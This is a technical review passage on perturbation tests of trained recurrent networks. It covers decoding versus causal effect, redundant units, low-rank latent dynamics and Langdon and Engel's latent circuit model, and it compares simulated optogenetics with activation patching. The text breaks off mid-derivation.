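# Perturbation Tests of What a Trained Network's Internal Variables Do, from Simulated Optogenetics to Activation Patching

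## Why is it not enough that an internal variable correlates with behaviour?

A perturbation test checks an explanation of how a neural network works. Researchers change something inside the network, such as the activity of a few of its elements or the strength of a connection. They use the explanation to predict how the network will then behave, and compare the prediction with what happens. The method is modelled on neuroscience experiments that switch nerve cells on and off with light to see how the rest of the circuit and the animal respond. It is useful for artificial networks because, as in brains, many internal quantities rise and fall with the task, and some of them play no part in performing it.

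An artificial network is made up of units. Each unit holds a number, called its activity, and influences other units through weighted connections. Much of the literature also calls these units "neurons", but keeping that word for biological cells helps because models and brains are often discussed together.

### A network that stores one bit

In a recurrent network the units feed back on one another, so the state at one moment depends on the state just before it. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, use a common form, given here without the constant offset that some versions add to each unit:

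$$\tau \frac{dr}{dt} = -r + \tanh\left(W^{\text{rec}} r + W^{\text{in}} u\right)$$

Here $r$ is the list of all the units' activities and $u$ is the list of external inputs. The table $W^{\text{rec}}$ holds the strength of each connection between units, and $W^{\text{in}}$ holds the strength of each connection from an input to a unit. The function tanh converts any number to one between −1 and 1. The term $-r$ pulls every activity towards zero, while the tanh term pulls it towards a value set by the other units and the inputs. The time constant $\tau$ sets how fast this happens. A computer runs the equation in small steps. In one of their networks, Dinc and colleagues set $\tau$ to 10 milliseconds and the step to 5 milliseconds, so a unit's new activity is half its old activity plus half the current value of the tanh term.

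Their networks learned the flip-flop task, which *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) credits to Sussillo and Barak (2013). At each step, an input channel has a 5% chance of carrying a pulse, either +1 or −1, and otherwise carries zero. The network has to output the sign of the most recent pulse. Pulses arrive twenty steps apart on average, and a unit with no connections would lose all but a millionth of its activity in that time, so only feedback among the units can preserve the sign.

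Training starts from random connection strengths. The computer runs a batch of trials, measures the squared difference between the output and the correct answer, calculates how a small change in each connection would alter that error, and adjusts every connection slightly to reduce it. Dinc and colleagues repeated this for 5,000 rounds of 50 trials each. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) includes a variant in which the error counts only after a delay, so a network cannot succeed by passing the pulse straight through. In both versions, the error depends only on the output, so the researcher has to find out afterwards how the network stores the sign.

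The usual solution is a pair of attractors, states to which the network returns after a small disturbance, one for each sign. An unstable state lies between them, and a pulse carries the network across it. Following a hundred activities at once is awkward, so researchers summarise them in a latent variable, a quantity computed from the joint activity of many units. The simplest kind is a weighted sum:

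$$\kappa(t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i\, r_i(t)$$

where $N$ is the number of units and $n_i$ the weight of unit $i$. With suitable weights, $\kappa$ in a trained flip-flop network sits at a positive value after a positive pulse and at a negative value after a negative one. For a task with two channels, Dinc and colleagues found four attractors in the plane of two latent variables, one for each combination of signs.

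### Tuning, decoding and an idle copy

Two measurements relate internal activity to a variable of interest. A tuning curve gives a single unit's average activity for each value of the variable, and the unit is tuned if the curve is not flat. Decoding recovers the variable from the activity of many units. The researcher fits a rule, often another weighted sum, and then tests it on trials not used in the fitting. AI researchers generally call such a rule a probe. Both measurements establish that the activity and the variable are correlated, and a very small network is enough to show how little may follow from that.

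In this example, one unit, A, has activity $a$, a connection of strength 2 to itself and an input of strength 3. The network's output is $a$.

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = -a + \tanh(2a + 3u)$$

Between pulses, $u$ is zero and the activity $a$ is constant when $a = \tanh(2a)$, which holds at 0 and at about ±0.96. Zero is unstable, because any small deviation grows, and the other two states are attractors. A pulse of −1 that lasts two time constants moves $a$ from +0.96 to well below zero, and $a$ then settles at −0.96. So this single unit performs the flip-flop task.

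Now add a unit B, with activity $b$, that receives the same input as A and a connection of strength 2 from A, and that sends nothing to any unit or to the output:

$$\tau \frac{db}{dt} = -b + \tanh(2a + 3u)$$

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the difference $b - a$ shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 in every time constant, regardless of the input. After a short while the two activities are the same, even during pulses. B then has the same tuning as A, and a decoder that reads B alone recovers the stored sign without error. No number of trials can determine how a decoder that reads both units should weight them, because any two weights that add up to one give the same answer on every trial. But fixing B at zero leaves the output unchanged, whereas pushing A below zero reverses the output until the next pulse.

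Dinc and colleagues call a unit like B redundant because it reflects the latent variable but contributes nothing to it (in their terms, it has embedding weights but no encoding weights). Noise would make A and B differ a little, but that difference would not reliably show which one is the copy. A unit that contributes nothing to the memory can average over several noisy memory units and so track the stored sign better than any one of them does.

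Several studies have found such cases in networks that were not built to demonstrate them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could accurately read the count from the objects' internal vectors, but replacing those vectors did not affect the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in a recurrent model that solves puzzles such as mazes. Deleting the directions of activity that probes had identified had little effect on performance, or about the same effect as deleting random directions.

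In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) trained a network of 50 units to judge either the colour or the motion of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Using a linear decoder, they found the motion signal equally strong whether or not motion mattered on that trial, which suggests that the network lets irrelevant information through. But pushing the activity along the decoder's direction had little effect on the network's choices, while a push of the same size along a different direction representing motion, taken from a small circuit model of the same activity, did shift them.

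*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar dissociation in people. The category of a seen object could be decoded across much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people sorted the objects. Even for those signals, the evidence is only correlational. A decodable signal that does have effects may have effects that don't fit the theory. *Use and usability* (2026), a review of the concept of representation, points out that the rest of the system may use a state in a way that conflicts with the role the researcher gave it.

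Decoding is still useful. Dinc and colleagues looked for redundant units in networks trained on a three-channel flip-flop task and found few, if any. How strongly a unit reflected the stored signs correlated closely with how strongly it contributed to them, and the remaining units did neither. Tuning may therefore be a fair guide to function in a small network trained for one task. It is a poorer guide in systems where copies of a variable are useful, for instance when one brain region sends its results to another. Researchers cannot determine from a decoding score which of these situations holds.

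### Changing a variable from outside

Philosophers have long asked what it means for one thing to cause another. Manipulability theories hold that a cause is something one could use to change its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* begins with a version by Menzies and Price (1993) that rests on an agent's free actions, explains why free action is an inadequate basis, and turns to the notion of intervention in the work of Judea Pearl and James Woodward. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X from outside, in a way that can affect Y only through X, would change Y.

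A pulse of −1 changes both the activity of unit B and the output, but it is not an intervention on B because it also reaches the output through A. An experimenter may freely choose to silence a group of cells with light, but if the light also startles the animal, they can learn nothing about those cells from a change in behaviour.

Pearl's notation makes the contrast exact. Write $P(z>0 \mid b>0)$ for the probability that the output $z$ is positive on occasions when one observes B to be positive, and $P(z>0 \mid do(b=0.96))$ for the probability that it is positive when one holds B at 0.96 from outside. If positive and negative pulses are equally frequent, then in the two-unit network

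$$P(z>0 \mid b>0) = 1, \qquad P(z>0 \mid do(b=0.96)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

For A both probabilities are 1. Recordings of the undisturbed network give only the first kind of probability, which is the same for A and B. Jalaldoust and Zabeh (2025), in *A Causal Formulation of Spike-Wave Duality*, apply the same reasoning to a dispute about the brain, where the electrical spikes of single neurons and the waves that travel across whole populations of neurons both correlate with behaviour. They use a theorem which implies that no amount of observational data can settle whether the waves have effects of their own or are a by-product of the spikes. Settling it requires either assumptions about the causal structure or a suitable experiment.

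### Light in tissue and numbers in a simulation

Optogenetics brings experiments on living tissue close to this ideal. Experimenters make a chosen class of neurons produce light-sensitive ion channels, proteins in the cell membrane that let electric current through when light falls on them. The class may be excitatory neurons, which raise the activity of the cells they contact, or inhibitory neurons, which lower it (Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, 2026, *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*). Light on excitatory neurons activates an area, and light on inhibitory neurons can silence it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, value the technique because it yields causal rather than correlational maps of a circuit, and because passive recordings alone often cannot determine a model's parameters.

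Optogenetics is a rather blunt intervention, though. In the mouse experiments that *Mechanisms underlying the response of mouse cortical networks to optogenetic manipulation* (2019) tries to explain, the laser beam was much wider than the distance over which neurons interact and about as wide as the cortical area under study. Genetic targeting selects cells by type, and one type may include some cells that resemble unit A and others that resemble unit B. Dinc and colleagues accept that properly testing their theory in animals will have to wait for tools that can target thousands of neurons individually.

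A simulation removes most of these limits. A researcher can give the *Brain Modeling ToolKit*, a software package for simulating brain circuits, a list of the exact cells to perturb, then inject current into them to imitate the light. One project ran many thousands of such perturbations on a model of visual cortex. A researcher can also repeat a simulated trial exactly, even though simulated networks usually include noise, random numbers added to each unit's input at every step. By reusing the same random numbers, the researcher can run a trial with and without the perturbation, and the difference between the runs is the perturbation's effect on that trial. An animal never repeats a trial exactly, so the experimenter has to compare averages. In a simulation, the researcher can also change any set of connections, in any pattern, and then exactly reverse the changes. Light changes the activity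 of cells and offers no comparable control over the connections between them.

Researchers who study large AI models have the same access. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) lists optogenetics as a tool for studying brains alongside activation patching as a tool for studying AI. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another.

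### Activity, inputs and connections

The update equation offers three things to change, and the two-unit network responds to each in its own way.

| Target | Change | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Set $a$ to a new value between pulses, then release it | It returns to +0.96 from any value above zero and goes to −0.96 from any value below |
| Input | Add a constant positive input to A | Once the addition inside the tanh exceeds about 0.53, the negative attractor disappears for as long as the input lasts |
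| Connections | Reduce A's connection to itself from 2 to 0.9 | Both attractors disappear, and the output fades to zero after every pulse |

Changing a network's activity moves it to a different state but does not change the rules that determine how that state evolves. A sustained input changes those rules while it lasts. In the two-channel network of Dinc and colleagues, for example, input to one channel abolished two of the four attractors. Changing a connection alters the rules until someone restores the connection. A brief simulated flash of light acts as an input while it lasts, and the network's activity is still displaced when it ends.

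A perturbation can test different explanations depending on whether it changes a network's state, input or connections. Langdon and Engel observe that a description of the network's dynamics, meaning its attractors and the paths between them, can predict the effect of changing the state or input. To predict the effect of changing a connection, an explanation must also state how the connections produce those dynamics.

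### What the prediction is compared with

If perturbing a component changes behaviour, the component is causally relevant, but this does not establish its causal role. Hu and colleagues draw this distinction because disabling a component may alter behaviour under several rival accounts of what it does. They advise researchers to state the operation they think the component performs and derive from it where and when an effect should appear, which quantities should change, and which should stay roughly the same. A perturbation test needs such a prediction, and researchers compare predictions with results in two settings.

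In one kind of perturbation test, researchers study an artificial network, usually a task-trained one, meaning that it was trained to perform a task and not to match neural recordings. They use a simplified model of the network to predict what a perturbation will do. Langdon and Engel fitted an eight-node circuit to the activity of their network's 50 units, worked out how weakening a particular connection in the small circuit should affect its choices, and made the corresponding change in the large network. Because researchers can inspect every unit and connection in the large network, a failed prediction is fairly direct evidence against either the small circuit or the way they translated the change between the two.

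In the other setting, the target is a living circuit, and the prediction comes from a data-constrained network, which is trained to fit recorded neural activity. Sourmpis and colleagues match each unit to one recorded neuron and fit the network to trials without light. Then, with no further fitting, they compare its response to simulated light with the real circuit's response. To show why a good fit is insufficient, they built two artificial circuits of 500 simulated neurons in two areas. Only one circuit had connections from the second area back to the first, yet the two produced nearly identical average activity when left alone. Interfering with the second area revealed the difference. A failed prediction is harder to interpret in a real brain, because the fitted connections may be wrong, unrecorded neurons may matter, or the injected current may imitate the light poorly.

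## How is an optogenetic perturbation simulated in a trained network?

A researcher imitates a flash of light by adding numbers to the inputs of chosen units for a few time steps, and then lets the network keep running. This is easy to code, but deriving a prediction specific enough to test is harder. Much of the theory therefore concerns low-rank networks, whose connections follow a simple pattern that lets a researcher calculate the response in advance.

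### Units, pulse and comparison

With $p$ standing for the list of extra inputs, each time step of length $\Delta t$ takes the activities from $r$ to

$$r_{\text{next}} = r + \frac{\Delta t}{\tau}\left[\tanh\left(p + W^{\text{in}} u + W^{\text{rec}} r\right) - r\right]$$

The researcher first decides which units get a nonzero entry in $p$. They may choose units at random, by tuning, by contribution to a latent variable, or by how much behaviour changed when they perturbed each unit alone. Tuning is the most practical criterion in animals, because researchers can measure a neuron's tuning from recordings but not its contribution to a latent variable.

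Researchers then choose the sign, size and duration of the pulse. A positive entry pushes a unit's activity up and a negative one pushes it down. Because the pulse enters inside the tanh, its effect saturates. Once a negative pulse is strong enough to pull the unit towards a value close to −1, doubling its size makes hardly any difference, and only a longer pulse will move the unit further. This differs from silencing a neuron with light, which stops it firing, because a strong negative pulse drives a tanh unit to the opposite of its strongest positive response.

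A reset, in which the researcher overwrites the activity of some units at a single moment and immediately releases them, is easier to analyse than a pulse. A researcher can also clamp a latent variable by overwriting it at every step. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, did this with a simulated agent that moves along a track and earns a reward by stopping in a particular zone. A cue marks the zone on half of the trials, and on the rest the agent has to work out its position from its own speed. At each step they converted the network's activity into principal components, which are weighted sums ordered by how much of the variation in activity they capture. They replaced the first two with fixed values and converted the result back into unit activities. The agent never stopped on the track when the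 values were typical of places far from the zone, and it stopped everywhere when they were typical of the zone or the stretch just before it.

After the intervention, the researcher compares the latent variable's path with the predicted path and with its path in an undisturbed run. This comparison is usually most informative several time constants after the pulse ends, because the pulse directly changes the activity of the targeted units and any readout that includes them.

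### Why low-rank networks allow exact predictions

A network of 100 units has 10,000 possible connections. In a network of rank one, two lists of 100 numbers, $m$ and $n$, determine all of them:

$$W^{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{N}\, m\, n^{T}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad W^{\text{rec}}_{ij} = \frac{m_i\, n_j}{N}$$

In a rank-one network, the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$ is the product of one number for the sender and one for the receiver. The connection matrix of a rank-$K$ network is the sum of $K$ matrices of this kind, and cannot be written as a sum of fewer. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic introduced this class of models in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017), where they added a structured low-rank part to random connections. *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks* (2026) extends the approach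 to networks with noise.

The latent variable is again the weighted sum $\kappa = n^T r / N$, now with the list $n$ from the connections as its weights. The total input that unit $i$ receives from the other units is then $m_i \kappa$, so every unit receives the same signal, scaled by its own $m_i$. Dinc and colleagues call the numbers in $n$ encoding weights, because they determine how much each unit contributes to $\kappa$, and the numbers in $m$ embedding weights, because they determine how strongly $\kappa$ drives each unit. Without external input, each unit follows

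$$\tau \frac{dr_i}{dt} = -r_i + \tanh(m_i \kappa)$$

Multiplying this equation by $n_i/N$ and adding up over all units gives

$$\tau \frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i \tanh(m_i \kappa)$$

The right-hand side contains $\kappa$ and fixed weights but no individual activities. The dynamics of the latent variable are therefore closed, meaning its present value determines its future, whichever combination of activities produced it. An external input or pulse adds a term inside the tanh.

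When $\kappa$ holds steady, unit $i$ settles at $\tanh(m_i \kappa)$, so its tuning depends only on its embedding weight $m_i$. A unit with a large $m_i$ and an $n_i$ of zero is therefore tuned to the latent variable but contributes nothing to it. The idle unit B in the two-unit network is redundant in exactly this way.

The other consequence concerns resets. Suppose the researcher changes the activities by a list of amounts $\Delta r$ that is orthogonal to $n$, which means that the sum of $n_i \Delta r_i$ is zero. Then $\kappa$ has the same value as before, and since its future depends only on that value, it continues as if nothing had happened. The tanh terms are identical in the disturbed and undisturbed networks, and subtracting one equation from the other leaves

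$$\tau \frac{d\,\Delta r}{dt} = -\Delta r, \qquad \Delta r(t) = \Delta r(0)\, e^{-t/\tau}$$

So the disturbance decays with the unit's own time constant, and less than 1% of it remains after five time constants.

A rank-$K$ network has $K$ latent variables, each with its own encoding and embedding weights, and together they form a closed system in the same way. In *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (2020), Beiran and colleagues derived a corresponding result for the form of network that most of this literature uses, and showed that such a system can approximate any $K$-dimensional dynamics if the network contains enough distinct populations of units. Low rank therefore limits how many variables a network can compute with, but not how complicated their behaviour can be. In a network of 200 units and rank 2, a reset can have a lasting effect only through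 two of the 200 independent directions in which activity can change. Dinc and colleagues regard this as their main prediction for animals: activity may vary in many dimensions, but perturbing it should matter along only a few of them.

The weights $m$ and $n$ are not unique. Doubling $n$ and halving $m$ gives the same connections and a latent variable twice as large, and with several latent variables one can also mix them. These changes don't alter which directions are harmless, and a unit with zero encoding weights still has zero encoding weights afterward. But they make it risky to attribute an effect to a single latent variable. Dinc and colleagues advise treating an intervention as acting on the whole set of encoding directions.

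### A memory made of four units

Take four units with $m = (1,1,1,1)$ and $n = (4,4,0,0)$. The latent variable is then $\kappa = r_1 + r_2$, every unit receives exactly this sum as its input, and

$$\tau \frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + 2\tanh(\kappa)$$

The latent variable is stable at about +1.915 and −1.915 and unstable at zero, so the network stores one bit. In the positive state, all four units have an activity of 0.957. The units have the same tuning, so no one could distinguish them using recordings of the settled network.

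Resetting units 1 and 2 from 0.957 to −0.957 moves $\kappa$ immediately to −1.915, and units 3 and 4 follow within a few time constants. The same reset applied to units 3 and 4 leaves $\kappa$ at 1.915, so both units return to 0.957 and the memory is intact. Resetting only unit 1, to −0.5, lowers $\kappa$ to 0.457. Because $\kappa$ is still positive, it climbs back, taking about four time constants to reach 1.8. A researcher who tried only this reset might wrongly conclude that unit 1 plays no part in the memory. Resetting unit 1 alone switches the bit only if the unit is set below −0.957, which is close to the lower limit of a tanh unit.

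Pulses behave a little differently from resets, as the lower half of the table shows.

| Perturbation, starting from $\kappa = 1.915$ | $\kappa$ just afterwards | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Reset units 1 and 2 to −0.957 | −1.915 | The bit has switched |
| Reset units 3 and 4 to −0.957 | 1.915 | Units 3 and 4 recover |
| Reset unit 1 to −0.5 | 0.457 | $\kappa$ returns to 1.915 |
| Pulse of −3 to units 1 and 2 for one time constant | −0.53 | $\kappa$ falls to −1.915 |
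| Pulse of −3 to units 3 and 4 for any duration | 1.915 | Units 3 and 4 recover |
| Pulse of +3 to unit 1 and −3 to unit 2 for five time constants | Below 0.02 | Slight noise can send $\kappa$ either way |

During the pulse to units 3 and 4, their activity settles near −0.8. Anyone reading the stored bit from those two units would conclude that it had switched during the pulse and switched back afterward.

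The pulse with opposite signs is orthogonal to $n$, since +3 and −3 cancel in the weighted sum, yet it almost erases the memory. The rule about orthogonal changes applies to changes in activity, and the tanh turns equal and opposite inputs into unequal changes in activity. Unit 1 was already close to its maximum and could hardly rise, while unit 2 could fall much further. A researcher testing the rule with pulses therefore has to check how the pulse changed the activities. Pulses to units with zero encoding weight avoid this problem.

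The effect of a pulse also depends on its duration. A pulse of −3 to units 1 and 2 has to last about 0.69 time constants to bring $\kappa$ to zero, or 7 milliseconds if $\tau$ is 10 milliseconds. Even an arbitrarily strong pulse needs 0.67 time constants. But in a simulation with steps of half a time constant, a pulse of −5 takes $\kappa$ just below zero in a single step and switches the bit. If the network was trained with such coarse steps, the stepwise equation defines the network and should be used for predictions.

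### The experiment of Dinc and colleagues

Dinc and colleagues carried out this kind of test on a larger scale, using a network of 100 units that stores two bits. To produce this network, they first trained one with unrestricted connections on the flip-flop task. They then trained a second, with connections restricted to rank 2, to reproduce the activity of the first. They chose the second network's two latent variables so that each matched one of the outputs.

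Dinc and colleagues added 100 redundant units to this network, all with encoding and input weights of zero. Their embedding weights were −1, 0 or 1, drawn at random with probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, so that roughly 20 of them would be tuned to the stored bits. The redundant units had no outgoing connections, which would have made them easy to identify from the table of connections. To hide this, the researchers added random numbers to the connections throughout the 200-unit network, so that the redundant units did influence the others. These numbers had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $0.7/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.05, which was roughly twice the spread of the structured connections.

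For each group, they designed a pulse from tuning alone, as an experimenter would have to. Each unit's input had the sign of its embedding weight for one latent variable, and they then flipped every sign so that the pulse would push the network from state (0,1) to state (0,0). They tracked the stored bits with two readouts. One used the encoding weights of the original units, and the other was a linear decoder fitted to the redundant units' activity at 1,000 time points.

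A 5-millisecond pulse (one time step) to the original units switched the stored state, and both readouts showed the change. Pulsing the redundant units for 100 milliseconds did not change the stored state. It did make the readout from those units wrong, but soon after the pulses ended, the two readouts agreed again. To an experimenter who recorded only from the redundant units, the memory would have seemed to change during stimulation and then recover.

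### What was built in and what was not

Without the random connections, this outcome was guaranteed, because Dinc and colleagues had set the encoding weights of the added units to zero, and a unit with zero encoding weight cannot affect the latent variables. The simulation is informative because the outcome also held with the random connections, which give the network full rank, a case the theorem does not cover.

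The memory probably survived for two reasons. First, if 20 redundant units each change their activity by 1, the input to each original unit changes by only about 0.2, upwards in some units and downwards in others. These changes are unrelated to the encoding weights, so they largely cancel in the weighted sum. Second, the random connections were too weak to sustain a disturbance. In large networks, purely random connections begin to sustain activity of their own when their standard deviation reaches about $1/\sqrt{N}$, and here it was 0.7 times that. Dinc and colleagues acknowledge that sufficiently strong random connections could overwhelm the memory.

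The comparison between the groups was also uneven. The pulse reached nearly all of the original units but only about 20 redundant ones, because the other redundant units had an embedding weight of zero for the latent variable. Making the pulse twenty times longer for the redundant units does not fully compensate, because a tanh unit has almost finished responding after a few time constants. This imbalance does not affect the theorem, but stimulating more redundant units might have disturbed the memory more through the random connections. The experiment used one example network, so it shows that tuned units can be ineffective even when they have many connections, but not how often this happens.

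It also leaves open whether training produces such units. Dinc and colleagues found hardly any in 50 three-bit networks of 100 units each, where the correlations among encoding, embedding and input weights were 0.87, 0.90 and 0.97. These correlations also explain why a pulse designed from tuning worked so well on the original units, because when the two kinds of weight agree, choosing units by their tuning is nearly as good as choosing them by their contribution.

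That agreement does not always hold. Hawes and Nolan added no units to their networks, yet they found that units with similar activity along the track could differ greatly in their effect on where the agent stopped. They could shift the stopping place predictably by changing the output of fewer than 2% of units when they chose the units by measured effect, but they needed larger groups when they chose them by contribution to the leading principal components. Principal components describe where activity varies most, which need not be where it has most influence, so this comparison is looser than one between $m$ and $n$. Still, it shows that after ordinary training, a unit's activity need not indicate its effect.

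### The same rule for connections

The distinction between encoding and embedding weights also predicts which changes in connections a network will tolerate. In the four-unit memory, changing $m_3$ and $m_4$ from 1 to −1 reverses the tuning of units 3 and 4 and has no effect on $\kappa$. Reducing $m_1$ and $m_2$ from 1 to 0.4 leaves every unit tuned in the same direction as before, but the equation becomes

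$$\tau \frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + 2\tanh(0.4\,\kappa)$$

and now $\kappa$ decays to zero from any starting point. The memory is gone, although the change in tuning was much smaller.

Dinc and colleagues did the equivalent in their two-bit network of 100 units to study representational drift, the gradual change in what individual neurons respond to while an animal's behaviour stays the same. Random changes to the embedding weights with a standard deviation of 0.8, restricted to directions orthogonal to the encoding weights, altered the tuning of many units but preserved all four attractors. Changes of only 0.1 along the encoding directions destroyed all four. In three-bit networks, a few hundred units were enough to withstand orthogonal changes, and a few thousand were enough for changes in random directions. Even networks of 300,000 units failed under changes along the encoding directions.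 The theorem behind these results holds only for small changes, so the attractors' survival at 0.8 is an empirical finding about the two-bit network.

### How far the assumptions hold

The derivation assumes that the connections are low-rank, the latent variable is a weighted sum of activities, and all units share the same time constant. If unit 1 in the four-unit network reacted faster than unit 2, the future of $\kappa$ would depend on which unit carried the signal. If the latent variable were a nonlinear function of the activities, the harmless directions would in general change with the state of the network, and no single list of encoding weights could identify them.

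The effect of an orthogonal disturbance also depends on the form of the network's equation. In most earlier work on low-rank networks, a unit's state is its incoming current, and the tanh is applied to that current afterwards. Orthogonal disturbances still decay in that version, but until they do, they can change the latent variable's course, as the pulse of opposite signs did above. Dinc and colleagues chose their equation partly because its latent dynamics remain closed under any disturbance of the activities. Disturbing a unit with an encoding weight of zero doesn't affect the latent variable in either version.

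Low rank is the most open to doubt of these assumptions. The most direct test of it since Dinc and colleagues posted their paper in February 2025 is by Hawes and Nolan. They trained their agents without restricting rank, then decomposed the connections into modes, which are products of the form $m\,n^T$, and ordered them by strength. The first two modes were on average about five times as strong as the rest and carried the agent's estimate of its position. A network rebuilt from the five strongest modes still earned more than 75% of the rewards at the speeds used in training, but earning more than 99% required at least 224 modes. When Hawes and Nolan halved the agent's speed, a network with 128 modes earned no rewards on trials without a cue.

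To find out what the weaker modes contribute, they perturbed the speed input for a single step, which pushed the two leading modes away from the correct position. The full network corrected the error on the next step. When they cut the connections down to two modes just before that step, the error remained. With the speed again halved, removing the connections from the weaker modes to either leading mode reduced rewards to zero on trials without a cue.

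So the leading latent variables in these networks are not closed. Many weak connections feed back into them, and a prediction using only the two strongest modes would miss the recovery. In the network of Dinc and colleagues, the random connections were larger on average than the structured ones and did no harm, whereas here much weaker modes were essential because training had shaped them. A researcher therefore cannot discard the rest of a connection table just because it is weak or looks disordered, and has to run the perturbation with and without it to see whether it matters.

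Nor does a push along the low-rank structure always have a large effect. In Wan and Rosenbaum (2025), in *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks*, the example is a linear network whose connections consist of one strong pattern $u$ and weak random ones:

$$\tau \frac{dz}{dt} = -z + \left(c\,u\,u^{T} + W_1\right) z + x, \qquad c = -10$$

Here $z$ is the activity, $x$ the input and $W_1$ the random part. Activity along $u$ produces feedback ten times as large and of opposite sign, so the response to a steady input along $u$ is only about $1/(1-c)$, or one eleventh, the size of the input. In Wan and Rosenbaum's simulation, this response was less than one eleventh as large as the response to an equally large input in a random direction. In the four-unit memory, feedback near the resting state instead enlarges the effect of a small steady input to units 1 and 2, by about a fifth,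 and a large enough input carries the network across the unstable point. Wan and Rosenbaum analyze only networks close to a stable equilibrium and far from any such unstable point, so their analysis does not contradict the flip-flop results. But it shows that a researcher has to predict a pulse's effect from the full latent equation, including the sign of the feedback, and not just from the pulse's alignment.

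Aligning pulses with the latent structure can be useful even in networks that are not low-rank overall, if that structure drives the task. Zhang (2025), in *Enhancing the causal predictive power in recurrent network models of neural dynamics*, trained a network of 200 units on a delayed decision task, then trained a set of "twins" to copy its behaviour and the activity of each unit. The twins matched the original almost perfectly without perturbation, but their connections differed substantially from the original's and from one another's. Applying the same pattern of pulses to the original and a twin made their activity diverge drastically, but pulses aligned with a low-rank structure that all the networks shared had very similar effects in all of them. Zhang found this structure by fitting small circuits to the networks' activity, following Langdon and Engel's latent circuit model.

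## Can a small circuit inferred from activity predict what happens when the large network is changed?

A researcher can read a low-rank network's latent variables from its table of connections. Most trained networks have no such simple table, and researchers usually have no table at all for a living brain. In the latent circuit model, published in February 2025, Langdon and Engel instead fit a circuit of a few nodes to a large network's activity. They then use the small circuit's connections to predict how the large network will behave when they change the large network's connections.

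### Eight nodes for fifty units

Their main example is the network that responds to either the colour or the motion of a stimulus, depending on the context. It has 50 units, 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory. Two inputs carry the context cue, and four carry the evidence for leftward motion, rightward motion, red and green. On each trial, a brief cue indicates the context, and the stimulus appears after a short delay. The correct choice is right for rightward motion or red, and left for leftward motion or green. The network must use the cued feature and ignore the other, so the same stimulus can require opposite choices in the two contexts. The strength of each feature, called its coherence, ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, and positive values favour a right choice.

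The latent circuit model consists of three equations:

$$y = Qx, \qquad \tau \frac{dx}{dt} = -x + \left[w^{\text{rec}} x + w^{\text{in}} u\right]_+, \qquad z = w^{\text{out}} x$$

Here $y$ lists the activities of the 50 units, $x$ lists the activities of the nodes, $u$ is the inputs and $z$ is the outputs. The brackets with a plus sign stand for the rectified linear function (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The large network's equation has the same form, with $y$ in place of $x$ and its own, much larger tables $W^{\text{rec}}$ and $W^{\text{in}}$.

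The table $Q$ has 50 rows and eight columns. Column $q_j$ is the pattern of activity across the 50 units that accompanies activity in node $j$. Langdon and Engel require the columns to be orthonormal, meaning each has length one and is perpendicular to the others. Multiplying the units' activities by the transpose $Q^T$ then recovers the nodes' activities.

Each of the eight nodes has a fixed identity, set by its input or output: two for context, two for motion, two for colour and two for choice. The fit determines the connection strengths and the patterns in $Q$ by minimising the sum of two errors, one between $Qx$ and the recorded activity and one between the small circuit's output and the output the task requires. The second error keeps the fit on activity that could perform the task. Without it, the nodes might reproduce large fluctuations unrelated to the choice.

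The small circuit explained 96% of the variance in the large network's activity on held-out trials ($r^2 = 0.96$). This was a favourable case, because the first eight principal components of that activity captured 97.9% of its variance.

In the fitted circuit, the nodes for rightward motion and red excite the right-choice node, and the nodes for leftward motion and green excite the left-choice node. The motion-context node inhibits both colour nodes, and the colour-context node inhibits both motion nodes. This inhibition suppresses the irrelevant feature before it can drive a choice, as in several earlier circuit models that neuroscientists built by hand.

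A circuit that has to perform the task might end up with these connections whatever activity it is fitted to. To check this, Langdon and Engel shuffled the activity among trial conditions, kept inputs paired with their correct outputs, and fitted new circuits. The new circuits also performed the task, but their connections were significantly less similar to the original circuit's than those of other circuits fitted to the real activity. The activity therefore constrained the connections beyond what the task required. The test does not show that the circuits fitted to shuffled activity lacked suppression, so it supports the particular circuit more than the general idea of suppression.

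### From one small connection to many large ones

If $y = Qx$ holds at every moment, the rate of change of $y$ must equal $Q$ times the rate of change of $x$. Inserting the equations of the two networks and multiplying by $Q^T$ gives

$$Q^T\left[W^{\text{rec}} Q x + W^{\text{in}} u\right]_+ = \left[w^{\text{rec}} x + w^{\text{in}} u\right]_+$$

Wherever everything inside the brackets is positive, the rectifier does nothing and both sides are linear. If they also agree for every small change in $x$ and $u$, their coefficients must be equal:

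$$Q^T W^{\text{rec}} Q = w^{\text{rec}}, \qquad Q^T W^{\text{in}} = w^{\text{in}}$$

The strength of the connection from node $j$ to node $i$ is how much of the pattern $q_j$ lies along $q_i$ after passing through the large network's connections. This definition works even if those connections are not low-rank, as long as activity that starts as a combination of the eight patterns remains one.

The same relation translates a change in the small circuit into a change in the large one. Suppose a researcher adds $\varepsilon\, q_i q_j^T$ to the large network's connections. Because the columns of $Q$ are orthonormal,

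$$Q^T\left(W^{\text{rec}} + \varepsilon\, q_i q_j^T\right) Q = w^{\text{rec}} + \varepsilon\, e_i e_j^T$$

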